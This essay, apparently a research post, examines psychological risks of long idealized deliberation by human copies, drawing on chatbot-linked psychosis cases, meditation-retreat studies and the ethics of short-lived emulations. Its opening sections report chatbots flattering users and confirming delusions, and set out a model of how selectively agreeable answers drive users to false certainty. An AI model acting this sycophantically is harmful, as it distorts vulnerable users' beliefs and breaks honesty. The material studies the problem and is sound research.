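Since 2025, psychiatrists have published cases of people who became deluded during long conversations with AI chatbots. Klaus Munkholm and Søren Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describe a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually began asking it deeply personal questions. Over eight weeks he became severely manic, believing he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market in a way that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

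*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot first warned her that it could not replace him, but later encouraged the idea and told her she wasn't crazy. She had barely slept and was taking a prescription stimulant. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, gone back to the stimulant and the chatbot, and again slept too little.

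Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Mania often begins in early adulthood and makes people talkative and full of grand plans, so the young man's long conversations may have been partly an early symptom.

Medical records provide the best figures on how common such cases are. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Zachary Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Researchers in Denmark found 38 patients whose notes described harm from chatbots, out of a total that Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) gives as nearly 54,000.

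AI companies have published broader estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs about reality.

| Source | Population | Rate | What the rate measures |
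|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records | Mental health patients | 1 in 7,700 | Psychosis linked to chatbot use |
| Danish records | Psychiatric patients | 1 in 1,400 | Any harm from chatbots in the notes |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | 1 in 1,400 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Severe potential to distort beliefs |

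None of these figures measures how often chatbots cause psychosis. The hospital figures miss people who never sought care and patients whose doctors didn't record their chatbot use. OpenAI's figure of 1 in 1,400 includes people who would have been ill anyway, and it is not surprisingly high, since schizophrenia alone affects about 1 in 300 people worldwide.

The Vanderbilt study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives some evidence about cause. Three raters read the notes and classified the chatbot's role. In 64 percent of the cases, the chatbot mainly made an existing condition worse, and it rarely set off new symptoms. But 61 percent of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, so the "existing" condition may often have been an illness that was only just developing.

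Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. If cases had been spread evenly over the period, about 16 would have come after the release. Flattery could explain the difference, but so could growth in chatbot use.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, and all contained talk of subjects such as consciousness or awakening. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how often such conversations end badly. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested recent chatbots on conversations from 18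 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals.

### How agreement feeds back

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how sycophancy could turn a slight suspicion into near-certainty, even in someone who reasons perfectly from what they believe about the chatbot.

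Suppose vaccines are safe, but a user has no idea whether they are. In each round, the user says "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match their current belief. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing the other way. It reports one of them, and the user updates their belief.

Each report multiplies the odds in favour of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the user hears 12 more reports for one side than for the other, the odds reach about 130 to 1 (1.5<sup>12</sup>), or more than 99 percent certainty.

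An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, so its reports support the false view only 40 percent of the time, and the user almost always avoids becoming certain of it. A sycophantic chatbot picks whichever fact best supports what the user has just said. Even if it never lies, it can support the false view whenever at least one of the two facts points that way:

1 − 0.6² = 0.64, or 64 percent of the time.

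Users who voice the false view are therefore more likely to hear support for it, which makes them more likely to voice it again. If the chatbot can also invent facts and always agrees, about half of users end up certain of the falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Warning the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the danger but did not remove it. Warned users could detect a chatbot that agreed nearly all the time, but they were more vulnerable to one that agreed about half the time. They also did worse when the chatbot selected true statements than when it invented false ones, probably because selection is harder to spot.

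The model shows that the loop can arise without irrationality, but not that it caused the real cases, in which lack of sleep or an emerging illness may have mattered more. People do seem to like this kind of reply. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Training models on such ratings may therefore encourage these replies.

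### Consulting a machine that answers in one's own voice

A person in an HCH tree also consults copies of themselves, who reply instantly and find their way of thinking natural. These copies could do harm even without flattering the person. Chandra and colleagues mention co-rumination, in which two friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Two copies in the same low mood could easily do this.

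But nobody has trained a copy to please. If the original person is a blunt critic, so is the copy. The loop in the model also depends on answers that follow the user's latest opinion. A copy can't follow the asker's opinion if the sub-question doesn't reveal it, so a designer could require neutral wording. Any bias the person had when scanned could still push every answer the same way, but it would not grow in response to the asker's beliefs.

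A copy's short life also protects it. The young man's delusions developed over eight weeks, and the woman's developed after very little sleep, whereas a two-hour copy can start rested and with no earlier conversation to build on. Strong HCH weakens this protection, because a delusion could survive in the shared memory. One person in Moore and colleagues' study saved a message that seemed to preserve the chatbot's personality and pasted it into one new conversation after another.

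A person who deliberates for a century with only copies of themselves for company is most at risk. Both patients recovered after doctors who did not share their delusions treated them in hospital. In a community of copies, those who noticed that something was wrong might find the same delusion convincing, so the designer would need to include people with different beliefs and give them the power to interrupt the deliberation.

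## What intensive meditation retreats show about prolonged introspection

On an intensive meditation retreat, mostly healthy people choose to watch their own minds for many hours a day, over a period of a weekend to several months. Few human activities come closer to the long introspection that idealized deliberation might involve. Retreats also involve neither the drugs nor the coercion that make evidence from psychedelics and prisons hard to interpret.

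### A day on retreat

At the ten-day courses founded by the teacher S. N. Goenka, a bell wakes students at 4 a.m. and lights go out at about 9:30 p.m. Students meditate for two hours before breakfast, three before lunch, four in the afternoon and nearly two in the evening, before and after a recorded talk. That makes almost 11 hours a day, or over 100 in ten days. They may not read, write or talk to each other.

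Other retreats are gentler. *Intensive training induces longitudinal changes in meditation state-related EEG oscillatory activity* describes the Shamatha Project, a study of two three-month retreats in Colorado in 2007. Participants meditated alone for five to six hours a day, met as a group twice a day, and saw their teacher privately once a week.

### People who ran into trouble

In *Adverse effects of meditation* (1992), the psychologist Deane Shapiro asked 27 experienced meditators about their past practice, then questioned them again one month and six months after a retreat. They reported more good effects than bad. But 17 of them (63 percent) reported at least one bad effect, and two (7 percent) had severe ones. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (2019) says that these two became disoriented and depressed and stopped meditating. Because the sample was so small, the true rate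 of severe effects could plausibly be from 1 to 24 percent.

Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *The varieties of contemplative experience*, give the most detailed account of what can go wrong. They interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators, most of them highly experienced, along with 32 teachers and clinicians. They sorted what the meditators described into 59 kinds of experience, including these:

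| Experience | Share of the 60 meditators |
|---|---|
| Fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia | 82% |
| Changed motivation or goals | 78% |
| Positive emotion, including bliss | 75% |
| Changed boundary between self and others or the world | 53% |
| Changed worldview | 48% |
| Delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs | 47% |
| Hallucinations, visions or illusions | 42% |
| Changes in concentration, memory or planning | 33% |

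The researchers looked for people who had struggled, and left out four who hadn't, so these figures don't show how common such experiences are among meditators. But the experiences can be serious. Symptoms lasted for a median of one to three years, and 17 percent of the meditators in the study needed hospital treatment.

The difficulties began during or just after a retreat for 72 percent of the meditators. About 60 percent said their symptoms eased when they meditated less, and a similar share said the symptoms returned when they resumed. This pattern makes coincidence less likely, although it relies on people's memories. A quarter had meditated for more than ten years before they first had trouble, so years of practice without problems do not guarantee that a person will stay well.

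The changes in motivation and worldview matter as much for idealized deliberation as the fear does, because they could alter what someone concludes even if that person seems perfectly well. But many people take up Buddhist practice because they want to change in this way, so the changes are not necessarily value drift.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (Farias, Maraldi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 83 studies and estimated that 8.3 percent of meditators have adverse effects. The rate was 3.7 percent in experiments but 33.2 percent in observational studies. One reason for the gap is that many experimenters don't ask participants about adverse effects. An earlier review cited in the paper found that only 36 of 231 trials reported on them, and some of the trials may have recorded only serious events such as hospital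 stays. Retreats may be another reason, since 42 percent of the people in the observational studies had attended one.

Even when researchers ask people directly about adverse effects, the answers vary greatly depending on the question. Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021) surveyed 434 Americans who had meditated at least once (*Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample*). Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 (*Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*). Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 396 distressed adults who had just used a meditation app for four weeks (*Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*).

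| What counts | Goldberg and colleagues | Van Dam and colleagues | Beloborodova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unusual experience | Not asked | 96.6% | Not asked |
| At least one item on a symptom checklist | 50.0% | 78.3% | 41.9% |
| At least one such item that the person found distressing | Not asked | Not reported | 18.4% |
| Yes to one general question | 32.3% | 31.4% | 10.1% |
| Some trouble functioning | 10.6% | 9.1% | About 3% |

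The figures in the last column all come from the same people, so they show how much the rate of adverse experiences depends on the definition. If every item on the checklist counts, four in ten people had an adverse experience. But more than half of those people found none of their experiences distressing. One item, greater sensitivity to sound, had a positive average rating.

The wording of the general question also matters. The two larger surveys asked about "challenging, difficult or distressing" experiences, while the app study asked only about distressing ones, on the grounds that learning an instrument is also challenging and difficult. Beloborodova and colleagues had earlier used the broader wording with 315 students, and 27.9 percent said yes, compared with 10.1 percent in the app study. The students also ticked more items on the checklist (65.4 percent ticked at least one), so they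 probably had more bad experiences. If the general figure had fallen in the same proportion as the checklist figure, it would have been about 18 percent in the app study. The new wording may explain the rest of the difference.

Researchers also have to decide which unpleasant experiences count as harmful. In *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* (2021), 22 percent of 1,370 regular meditators reported particularly unpleasant experiences, but only 13 percent had experiences that the researchers classed as adverse.

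Surveys of regular meditators miss people who had a bad time and quit. Retreats can be even more selective. *Changes in peripheral oxytocin and vasopressin* describes month-long retreats that accepted only people who had already attended at least two retreats of a week or more. Goldberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including people who had tried meditation only once, but just 30 of their 434 participants had been on a retreat lasting several days, so their study provides little evidence about retreats.

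### What happens to people who don't meditate

People have anxious weeks whether or not they meditate, so a rate of distress among meditators means little without a comparison group. Ordinary mindfulness courses look safe in studies that include one. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study of 2,311 people on an eight-week course in mindfulness-based stress reduction, whose symptoms got worse no more often than those of people on a waiting list. Beloborodova and colleagues cite three randomized trials of digital programmes in which the meditators were less likely to get worse than the comparison group.

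Very short sessions also seem harmless. Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, randomly assigned 5,049 people to meditate or to use the internet as usual, for five or ten minutes. About 4 percent had a distressing experience, and meditators were no more likely to have one than internet users. Ten minutes produced more distress than five, but this comparison combined both groups, so the difference may only reflect the extra time in which a distressing experience could occur.

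In the app study, people who had meditated for less than five minutes in total blamed the app for bad experiences about as often as those who had meditated for longer. Beloborodova and colleagues infer that meditation did not cause the experiences. This is plausible for many of the experiences, but people chose for themselves how long to meditate, so someone who felt distressed in the first few minutes and stopped would have counted as a non-meditator.

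These comparisons all involve small amounts of meditation. The app users meditated for an average of 1.3 hours over four weeks. People in one study of an eight-week course averaged about 32 hours, which a student on the Goenka timetable would reach by the end of the third day. The comparisons are good evidence that moderate meditation rarely harms people, but they can't show that ten hours a day is safe.

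### Gains over three months

The Shamatha Project is better evidence about long retreats because it had a comparison group. *Shifting Baselines* reports that one group went on the first retreat while another waited at home. The researchers flew the waiting group to the retreat centre for the same tests, about three days early to adjust to the altitude. That group later went on its own retreat, so the researchers could check whether the same changes recurred.

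According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025), the 60 participants improved in attention, in managing their emotions and in general wellbeing. In one attention test, which resembled Mackworth's clock, they watched lines appear on a screen and pressed a button for the one in ten that was shorter. *The Influence of Buddhist Meditation Traditions on the Autonomic System and Attention* reports that their sensitivity declined less steeply over the course of the test when they took it halfway through the retreat and at the end than when they took it beforehand.

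A harder schedule can also go with better attention. *Plasticity of visual attention in Isha yoga meditation practitioners* describes an earlier study of 17 experienced meditators who practised for 10 to 12 hours a day for three months. The researchers tested how often the meditators spotted a second target that appeared very soon after a first, which people often miss. Their success rate rose from about 60 to 80 percent. A comparison group of novices went from 60 to 70 percent, so about half of the gain may have come from taking the test twice.

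These results are strong evidence against the idea that months of introspection usually wear people down. But the volunteers were unusually well suited to the work. Those in the group that did the line test had an average of 2,668 hours of earlier practice. The volunteers also spent three months in beautiful surroundings with a teacher and no job, while the waiting group went on with ordinary life, so some of the gain in wellbeing may have come from those conditions. And one or two people could easily have done badly without it showing in an average over 60.

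The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because most people may benefit from a long retreat while a small minority are seriously harmed. None of these studies reliably estimates the size of that minority.

### How a retreat might cause harm

Lack of sleep is one likely cause. The Goenka timetable allows at most six and a half hours in bed. In the interviews by Lindahl and colleagues, 62 percent of the meditators mentioned changes in their sleep, usually sleeping less. Some felt they needed less sleep, which is also a common sign of mania, so the lost sleep may sometimes have been a symptom of trouble that had already begun.

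Silence and stillness may help explain some of the hallucinations. The Harvard neuroscientist Matcheri Keshavan, quoted in MyLittleBird's *meditation and the risk of adverse reactions* (2021), suggests that neurons may start firing on their own when someone sits still with their eyes closed for ten hours a day, though this is only a hypothesis.

People can also pay too much attention to what is going on inside them. Beloborodova and colleagues suggest that beginners may become more aware of painful thoughts and memories before they have learned to accept them. Similarly, in the theory of depersonalization described earlier, anxious self-monitoring brings back the feeling of unreality.

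Some of the strangest effects are on the sense of self. Meditators told Lindahl and colleagues that the boundary between themselves and the world had dissolved, or that their thoughts no longer seemed to belong to them. A quarter lost the sense that they were performing their own actions, including speaking. A quarter, including some of the same people, lost a more basic sense of existing at all.

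People reacted to the loss of boundaries with anything from curiosity or bliss to terror. Farias and colleagues suggest that the reaction may depend on a person's beliefs, since a religious meditator might welcome a loss of individual self that would frighten someone else. A deliberator in such a state might be calm and still have trouble saying what they value, because their wishes could seem to belong to nobody.

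### Who is at risk

Van Dam and colleagues found that people who had been on retreats reported more adverse effects. Intensive practice may be more dangerous, but people who have practised more have also had more chances for something to go wrong. If every retreat carried the same 5 percent risk, about 40 percent of people would have had trouble at least once after ten retreats. People with psychological problems may also be keener to meditate. In an early survey of 574 people who practised transcendental meditation, the most experienced had more symptoms, but they also had more psychological problems before they started.

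Past mental illness and childhood adversity both predict more bad experiences, but screening would still miss many cases. Farias and colleagues collected published case reports, mostly of severe reactions such as psychosis, and 17 of the 31 people described had no history of mental illness.

Guidance probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. A survey described in *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* (2019) found that unwanted effects were more likely when people practised alone. But 75 percent of the meditators Lindahl and colleagues interviewed were working with a teacher when their difficulties began, and some said an unsympathetic teacher had made things worse. A designer who gives the deliberator a companion should therefore choose one who will take distress seriously and let the person stop.

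### Watching thoughts and following them

In most meditation, people learn not to follow their thoughts. Someone counting breaths who starts to plan dinner notices the plan and goes back to the breath. A deliberator would follow a thought, test it and write down the result, and the thought would usually be about something other than their own experience. Working on a proof for ten hours is therefore unlikely to dissolve a person's sense of being separate from the world.

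Deliberating about some questions, such as what a self is or what makes an experience good, may involve looking inward, much as a meditator does. Some Buddhists practise analytical meditation, in which they reason step by step about such questions. Of the 60 meditators in the 2017 study, 25 had tried it, but only one was mainly doing it when the difficulties began. This is little evidence that analytical meditation is safe, because only two of the 60 had ever made it one of their main practices.

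The conditions of a retreat carry over to long deliberation more easily than the meditation technique does. Little sleep and long hours of silence could harm even people who don't introspect. Researchers could test this by running a retreat in which half of the volunteers meditate and the other half work on a hard problem, with the same timetable and silence for both groups. Until someone does, designers of long deliberations should assume that the conditions are part of the danger and give deliberators full nights of sleep, exercise and daily conversation.

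The gains may not carry over to long deliberation either, because the volunteers in Colorado had spent three months training their attention, and three months of arguing with oneself might not train it the same way. A deliberator could meditate to stay stable, but this might also change their goals. In the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, 88 percent of people who had bad experiences were glad to have meditated, about the same as in the whole sample. Their approval is weak evidence that meditating was good for them, since it may have changed their values.

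The most experienced meditators give some idea of how much introspection people can tolerate over longer periods. In the 2017 study, 43 percent of participants had meditated for more than 10,000 hours, and 60 percent taught meditation. So even some people who have had serious difficulties can introspect a great deal and still hold a responsible role. But they usually spread those hours over many years and had ordinary lives in between. A person who deliberated for 40 hours a week would pass 10,000 hours in the fifth year and reach about 208,000 in a century.

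## What it might do to a person to know they are a short-lived copy

A copy that runs for two hours won't be worn down by weeks of silence, but it may realize something no meditator has had to face, which is that it is one of about a million copies and will end this afternoon. It remembers agreeing to a scan, and it now has a question in front of it and a machine that answers instantly in the copy's own style. It would not take long to work out its situation from these clues.

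Knowing that they are a short-lived copy might frighten a person, reduce their motivation or change their moral views. Nobody has ever been such a copy, so the human evidence comes from people who resemble one in a single respect, such as having little time left to live.

### Two hours to live

The 2012 critic feared that ending the simulation as soon as the person answers would fix their mind on death. It would also give them a reason never to finish. A fixed time limit removes that reason, because an HCH node ends after two hours whether or not it has answered. But a node that finishes early should keep its remaining time, or the person would again have a reason to delay.

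Dying people are less distressed than most of us would guess. In 2011, Alex Mitchell and colleagues combined 24 studies of 4,007 patients in palliative care and found that about 10 percent had an anxiety disorder, much the same as among other cancer patients. That figure leaves out ordinary fear. In 2017, Amelia Goranson and colleagues found that blog posts by people dying of cancer or motor neurone disease were more positive than posts by healthy people who imagined they were dying. The last words of prisoners facing execution were also more positive than those other people imagined for themselves in that position. However, people who blog or make a final statement have an audience and may hide their fear.

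All these people had months or years to get used to the idea. A copy has two hours, and it can't learn from earlier copies' experience, because each copy starts from the same saved state and learns of its situation for the first time. If every copy spent ten minutes coming to terms with this, the copies in a tree of 1,111,111 nodes would spend a total of 21 years on it. Ten minutes is a twelfth of a two-hour limit, but two-thirds of the 15 minutes that Ought allowed.

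Transient global amnesia is the closest human parallel to repeatedly discovering that one is a short-lived copy. For several hours, patients know who they are but can't form lasting memories, so they ask the same questions repeatedly. In a case the radio programme Radiolab described in 2011, Mary Sue Campbell had nearly the same conversation with her daughter about every 90 seconds, and was disappointed each time to learn that her birthday had already passed. Patients are often anxious, and reassurance helps only until they forget it.

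A node is better off than a person with the amnesia, since it remembers everything that happens within its two hours. The amnesia resembles the series of copies, not the life of any one of them. Campbell's repetitions suggest that copies would react to the same news in much the same way. A designer could therefore learn a lot from how one copy takes the news, and prepare the original differently if that copy takes it badly.

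### Whether the end of a copy is a death

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact Replica on Mars. He notes in *The unimportance of identity* that some people see this as merely the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller has made a terrible mistake and that someone else wakes up on Mars.

Parfit thought that whether the traveller survives matters less than both sides suppose. He thought what matters is relation R, which consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of them. Uzquiano explains in *What Matters in Survival* that relation R, unlike identity, can branch. If a machine makes two Replicas of me, I can't be identical to both, but my relation to each can contain everything that matters in survival.

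In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a variant much closer to HCH, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. The traveller can talk to his Replica, who feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself, so they are clearly two people. Parfit rejects the natural view that the traveller's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death. In Parfit (1987), the Replica tells the dying man not to worry, because the Replica will look after the man's children and write the book the man had planned.

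How long a copy has lived separately matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit accepted that a Replica who had lived separately for forty years would be a poor substitute for survival, but thought that one who had diverged ten days or ten minutes ago would be about as good. On this view, a two-hour copy loses very little when it ends, as long as the original or another copy carries on. Ending a copy who had deliberated for a century would be far closer to killing someone.

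In a passage collected on the web page *amnesia*, Parfit describes taking sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half-hour he could remember his past, but nobody would wake up the next day remembering what he was thinking. A copy in its last half-hour is in a similar position, except that it can leave a note that someone will use.

The opposing view is that each branch has its own interests. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1976 that when one person seems to divide into two, there were two people all along who shared a past. If so, the copy is a person whose life is about to end, and the original's good fortune compensates it no more than a twin's would. Even someone who rejects Lewis's theory can question Parfit's argument, which implies that the copy shouldn't mind ending, because the copy will have no more experiences after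 the two hours.

Perhaps there is no sharp line between amnesia and death. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), imagines a conscious AI called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. This seems rather like amnesia. If her last backup dated from when she was five years old, it would be much more like death. Losing two hours is near the harmless end of that scale, but the scale measures how much of Shriya is missing afterwards, so it doesn't settle how she should have felt as she fell.

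*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which slightly more philosophers thought that the traveller to Mars survives than thought he dies. The 2020 survey repeated the question and added one about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

| Question | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36% | 31% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35% | 40% |
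| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27% | 54% |

A copy of someone who holds the majority view on uploading would reach the odd conclusion that it is not the person whose childhood it remembers, and that its whole life will last two hours.

Other people's intuitions are flexible. In experiments published in 2018, Sara Weaver and John Turri found that people consistently judged that one person could be in two places at once after being duplicated. That same year, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found, in research with 952 participants, that people familiar with science fiction condemned mind uploading less. Neither team asked people how they would behave as a copy about to end, and few could answer that reliably.

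A person may accept an argument that they have nothing to fear and still be afraid. Parfit compared using the teletransporter to looking down from the top of a skyscraper, where he knew he was safe but was afraid anyway.

### Spurs and saved states

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulated workers to constantly make short-lived copies of themselves, which he calls spurs. A worker creates a spur at the start of the working day, and it ends or retires by the end of that day. Many of the tasks take an hour of subjective time. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because nobody has to pay for their rest and leisure, but what they learn is lost.

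Hanson predicts that emulated people will think of the end of a spur as a part of their life that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Each copy can also agree to the terms of its life before it exists. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that competition would favour people who accept such terms peacefully. The designer of an HCH tree can't count on that competition, because the first person in the tree would have grown up in our world thinking that people die once.

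Shulman describes a similar practice with a different purpose. An employer could regularly save an emulated person's state, pick the state in which they worked best, and start a copy from it for every short job. If a job needed more knowledge, a copy could learn the material first, and the employer would then save its new state. Deleting each copy after a short time would also prevent value drift. Before relying on a saved state, the employer could test copies of it exhaustively, put them in staged situations and inspect their software.

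According to Shulman, people who cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape. His scheme works best with people who would sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, as a soldier might die for a country, but who would be willing to do so a hundred million times. Hanson doubts that so much loyalty is necessary. He also points out that evolution and culture have long pushed humans toward being loyal team members, so pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility, which a deliberator badly needs.

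People already make a choice like the one Hanson describes. Before a colonoscopy, many patients accept midazolam, a sedative that leaves them able to respond to instructions but with little or no memory of the procedure. Few seem to dread this as the end of a person. But midazolam also reduces anxiety, so patients' calm during the procedure doesn't show that a clear-headed copy would be calm. Unlike a short-lived copy, the patient also expects to wake up and go home.

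A worker who makes a spur every day for a year remembers 365 occasions on which they were the one who carried on, but has no memory of being a spur. Their growing ease with the practice is therefore weak evidence of how the spurs feel. To learn that, they would have to read the spurs' reports or watch recordings.

Forgetting an experience doesn't make it painless. In 2017, Robert Sanders and colleagues reported on 260 patients under general anaesthesia who could still move one hand because the muscle relaxant had been kept out of that forearm. After doctors inserted a breathing tube, 12 patients squeezed a hand on request, and five of them signalled pain. Patients rarely remember such episodes. If a copy's two hours as a node were miserable, ending the copy would not undo the misery, and a million copies could suffer it.

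The philosopher Anders Sandberg has written most directly about the ethics of this. He gives an overview in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) and discussed the subject with a journalist in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He says death is usually bad partly because it irreversibly stops experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, and he says such "partial deaths" do not seem as bad. However, he thinks the suffering of an emulated human is as bad as any human's, and that we should assume emulations can suffer even if we have doubts.

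Sandberg leaves open whether an emulated person may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment knowing that a backup will replace them. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid it. An HCH tree would also need an exception to such rules, though a much milder one if the copies are comfortable.

### Reasons to stop trying

A copy that isn't afraid might still decide not to bother with the work. It has no use for pay, and nobody can promote or sack it. It could write a passable answer in ten minutes and spend the rest of its life listening to music.

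The psychologist Laura Carstensen has argued that when people feel that time is short, they care more about emotional meaning and less about acquiring knowledge. Britain returned Hong Kong to China in July 1997, and many residents saw this as an ending. Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz found that a year before the handover, older residents preferred to spend free time with someone close to them, while younger ones did not. Two months before it, both groups did. A copy with two hours left might likewise prefer thinking about its children to learning an unfamiliar branch of economics. However, the study asked about company, not work, and the residents expected to go on living after the handover.

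People can also make less effort as an ending approaches. In 2000, Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders reported that members of the US House of Representatives who were about to leave voted less often. Unlike a copy, though, those members had careers to arrange elsewhere.

On the other hand, people often work hard for results they won't see. Ulysses Grant finished his memoirs days before he died of throat cancer in 1885, so that his family would have money to live on. A copy that cares about its question has a similar reason to work hard, because its answer will outlast it. This reason is stronger near the top of the tree. A node on the lowest level may be checking one small calculation, with no idea what it is for, and could easily think that one answer in a million makes no difference. But every copy in the same position can reach the same conclusion, and the final result depends on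 their combined answers. Someone who understood this before the scan would be less tempted to slack off.

Hanson offers another reason to expect effort. Emulated people would agree to be placed in simulations they couldn't distinguish from reality, partly as tests. Anyone in an unusual situation, as a node is, would therefore suspect a test and behave especially well. But a copy that works hard only because someone may be watching is also likely to write what it thinks the watcher wants to read.

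### Finding oneself hypothetical

The person in Christiano's 2012 definition may never be simulated. Christiano expected the person to notice this soon, from the apparently infinite computing power around him, and expected it to change the person's view of how much hypothetical people matter.

Most people would say that a person who exists only in a definition can't be harmed and matters less than a person with a body. The imagined Christiano would find this hard to believe while drinking his coffee. He could decide that hypothetical people matter a great deal, since he appears to be one. Or he could decide that nothing in the workshop matters, because nobody is running it, and grow careless about the people he creates there.

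Either conclusion could affect the answer. One reader suggested that if people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might realize this and direct the machine to serve them instead of the biological humans outside. The person would also have moral views about the tools available. Christiano suggested that they might find companions by simulating worlds like Earth. A reader objected that this would create worlds full of terrible suffering, which no moral person inside the simulation would do, even if nobody outside minded.

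HCH has its own version of this problem. In the seven-level tree, the top node's ten questions lead to 1,111,110 further copies. If the top copy believes that each of these will really die, it may refuse to ask anything. The designer would then get only one person's unaided opinion after two hours.

Evidence suggests that people's sense of fairness shifts with their position. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist claimed about $100,000, and asked them to predict the judge's award and negotiate a settlement. When people learned their side before reading the file, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted awards about $18,600 higher than their opponents did. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28 to 6 percent.

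If someone changes their mind about the moral status of copies after learning that they are one, the change may be moral progress, because it responds to a true fact. But the copy now also has a personal stake in the question. Before the scan, a designer could ask the original to study the question and write down a considered view, including what they would think if they woke up as a copy. The copies could still disagree with that view, but they would have to explain what the original had missed.

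### Choosing and preparing the person

Shulman recommends careful selection and testing, and thinks the best candidates would combine ability with suitable values and views about personal identity. The obvious choice is someone who agrees with Parfit and doesn't mind ceasing to exist. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticized Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), asked why employers who can copy anyone wouldn't choose to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

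An employer might be happy with someone who would willingly disappear a million times, but idealized deliberation uses the person's values to decide what is good. Someone unusually relaxed about their own ending may also be unusually relaxed about other people's, which could make them a poor judge of how much a life is worth.

Preparing an ordinary person might be better. According to Philosophy Talk's *Parfit and the Selves That Matter*, accepting Parfit's view might make people less afraid of death, and Parfit reported that it had this effect on him. The best test of this idea is a 2018 survey of Hindus, Westerners and three groups of Buddhists by Shaun Nichols and colleagues. Tibetan monks, who denied most strongly that the self continues over time, feared death more than any other group, though the researchers had expected them to fear it least. The monks were also less willing to give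 up some of their own life to lengthen someone else's.

The monks may think about death more often than other people, or answer such questions more frankly, and they were not randomly assigned to become monks. Still, the result is evidence against a designer being able to remove people's fear of ending by giving them a course in philosophy.

Consent to the scan is also weaker than it looks, because the volunteer expects to get up afterwards and go home. One person does, but everyone else who remembers agreeing finds that they are a copy. The volunteer should rehearse that outcome, for example by spending a session as if it were their last two hours and then saying whether they would still agree. A rehearsal can't reproduce the real fear, but it might reveal that a volunteer had never taken the possibility seriously.

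### Whether to tell the copies

The simplest way to prevent all three effects would be to hide the truth from the copies. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, count systematic deception and wrongful destruction among ten wrongs that developers could easily commit against emulations while trying to make them safe. They think there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone resolves these problems, though they don't claim the problems are unsolvable. Misleading the copies in an HCH tree and then deleting them would risk both wrongs.

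Psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers. The American Psychological Association allows this if there is no good alternative and the study is unlikely to cause severe distress, but researchers must explain the deception afterwards. A short-lived copy would not exist after the study, so the designer would have to explain the deception in the copy's last few minutes, which is probably the cruellest time to do it.

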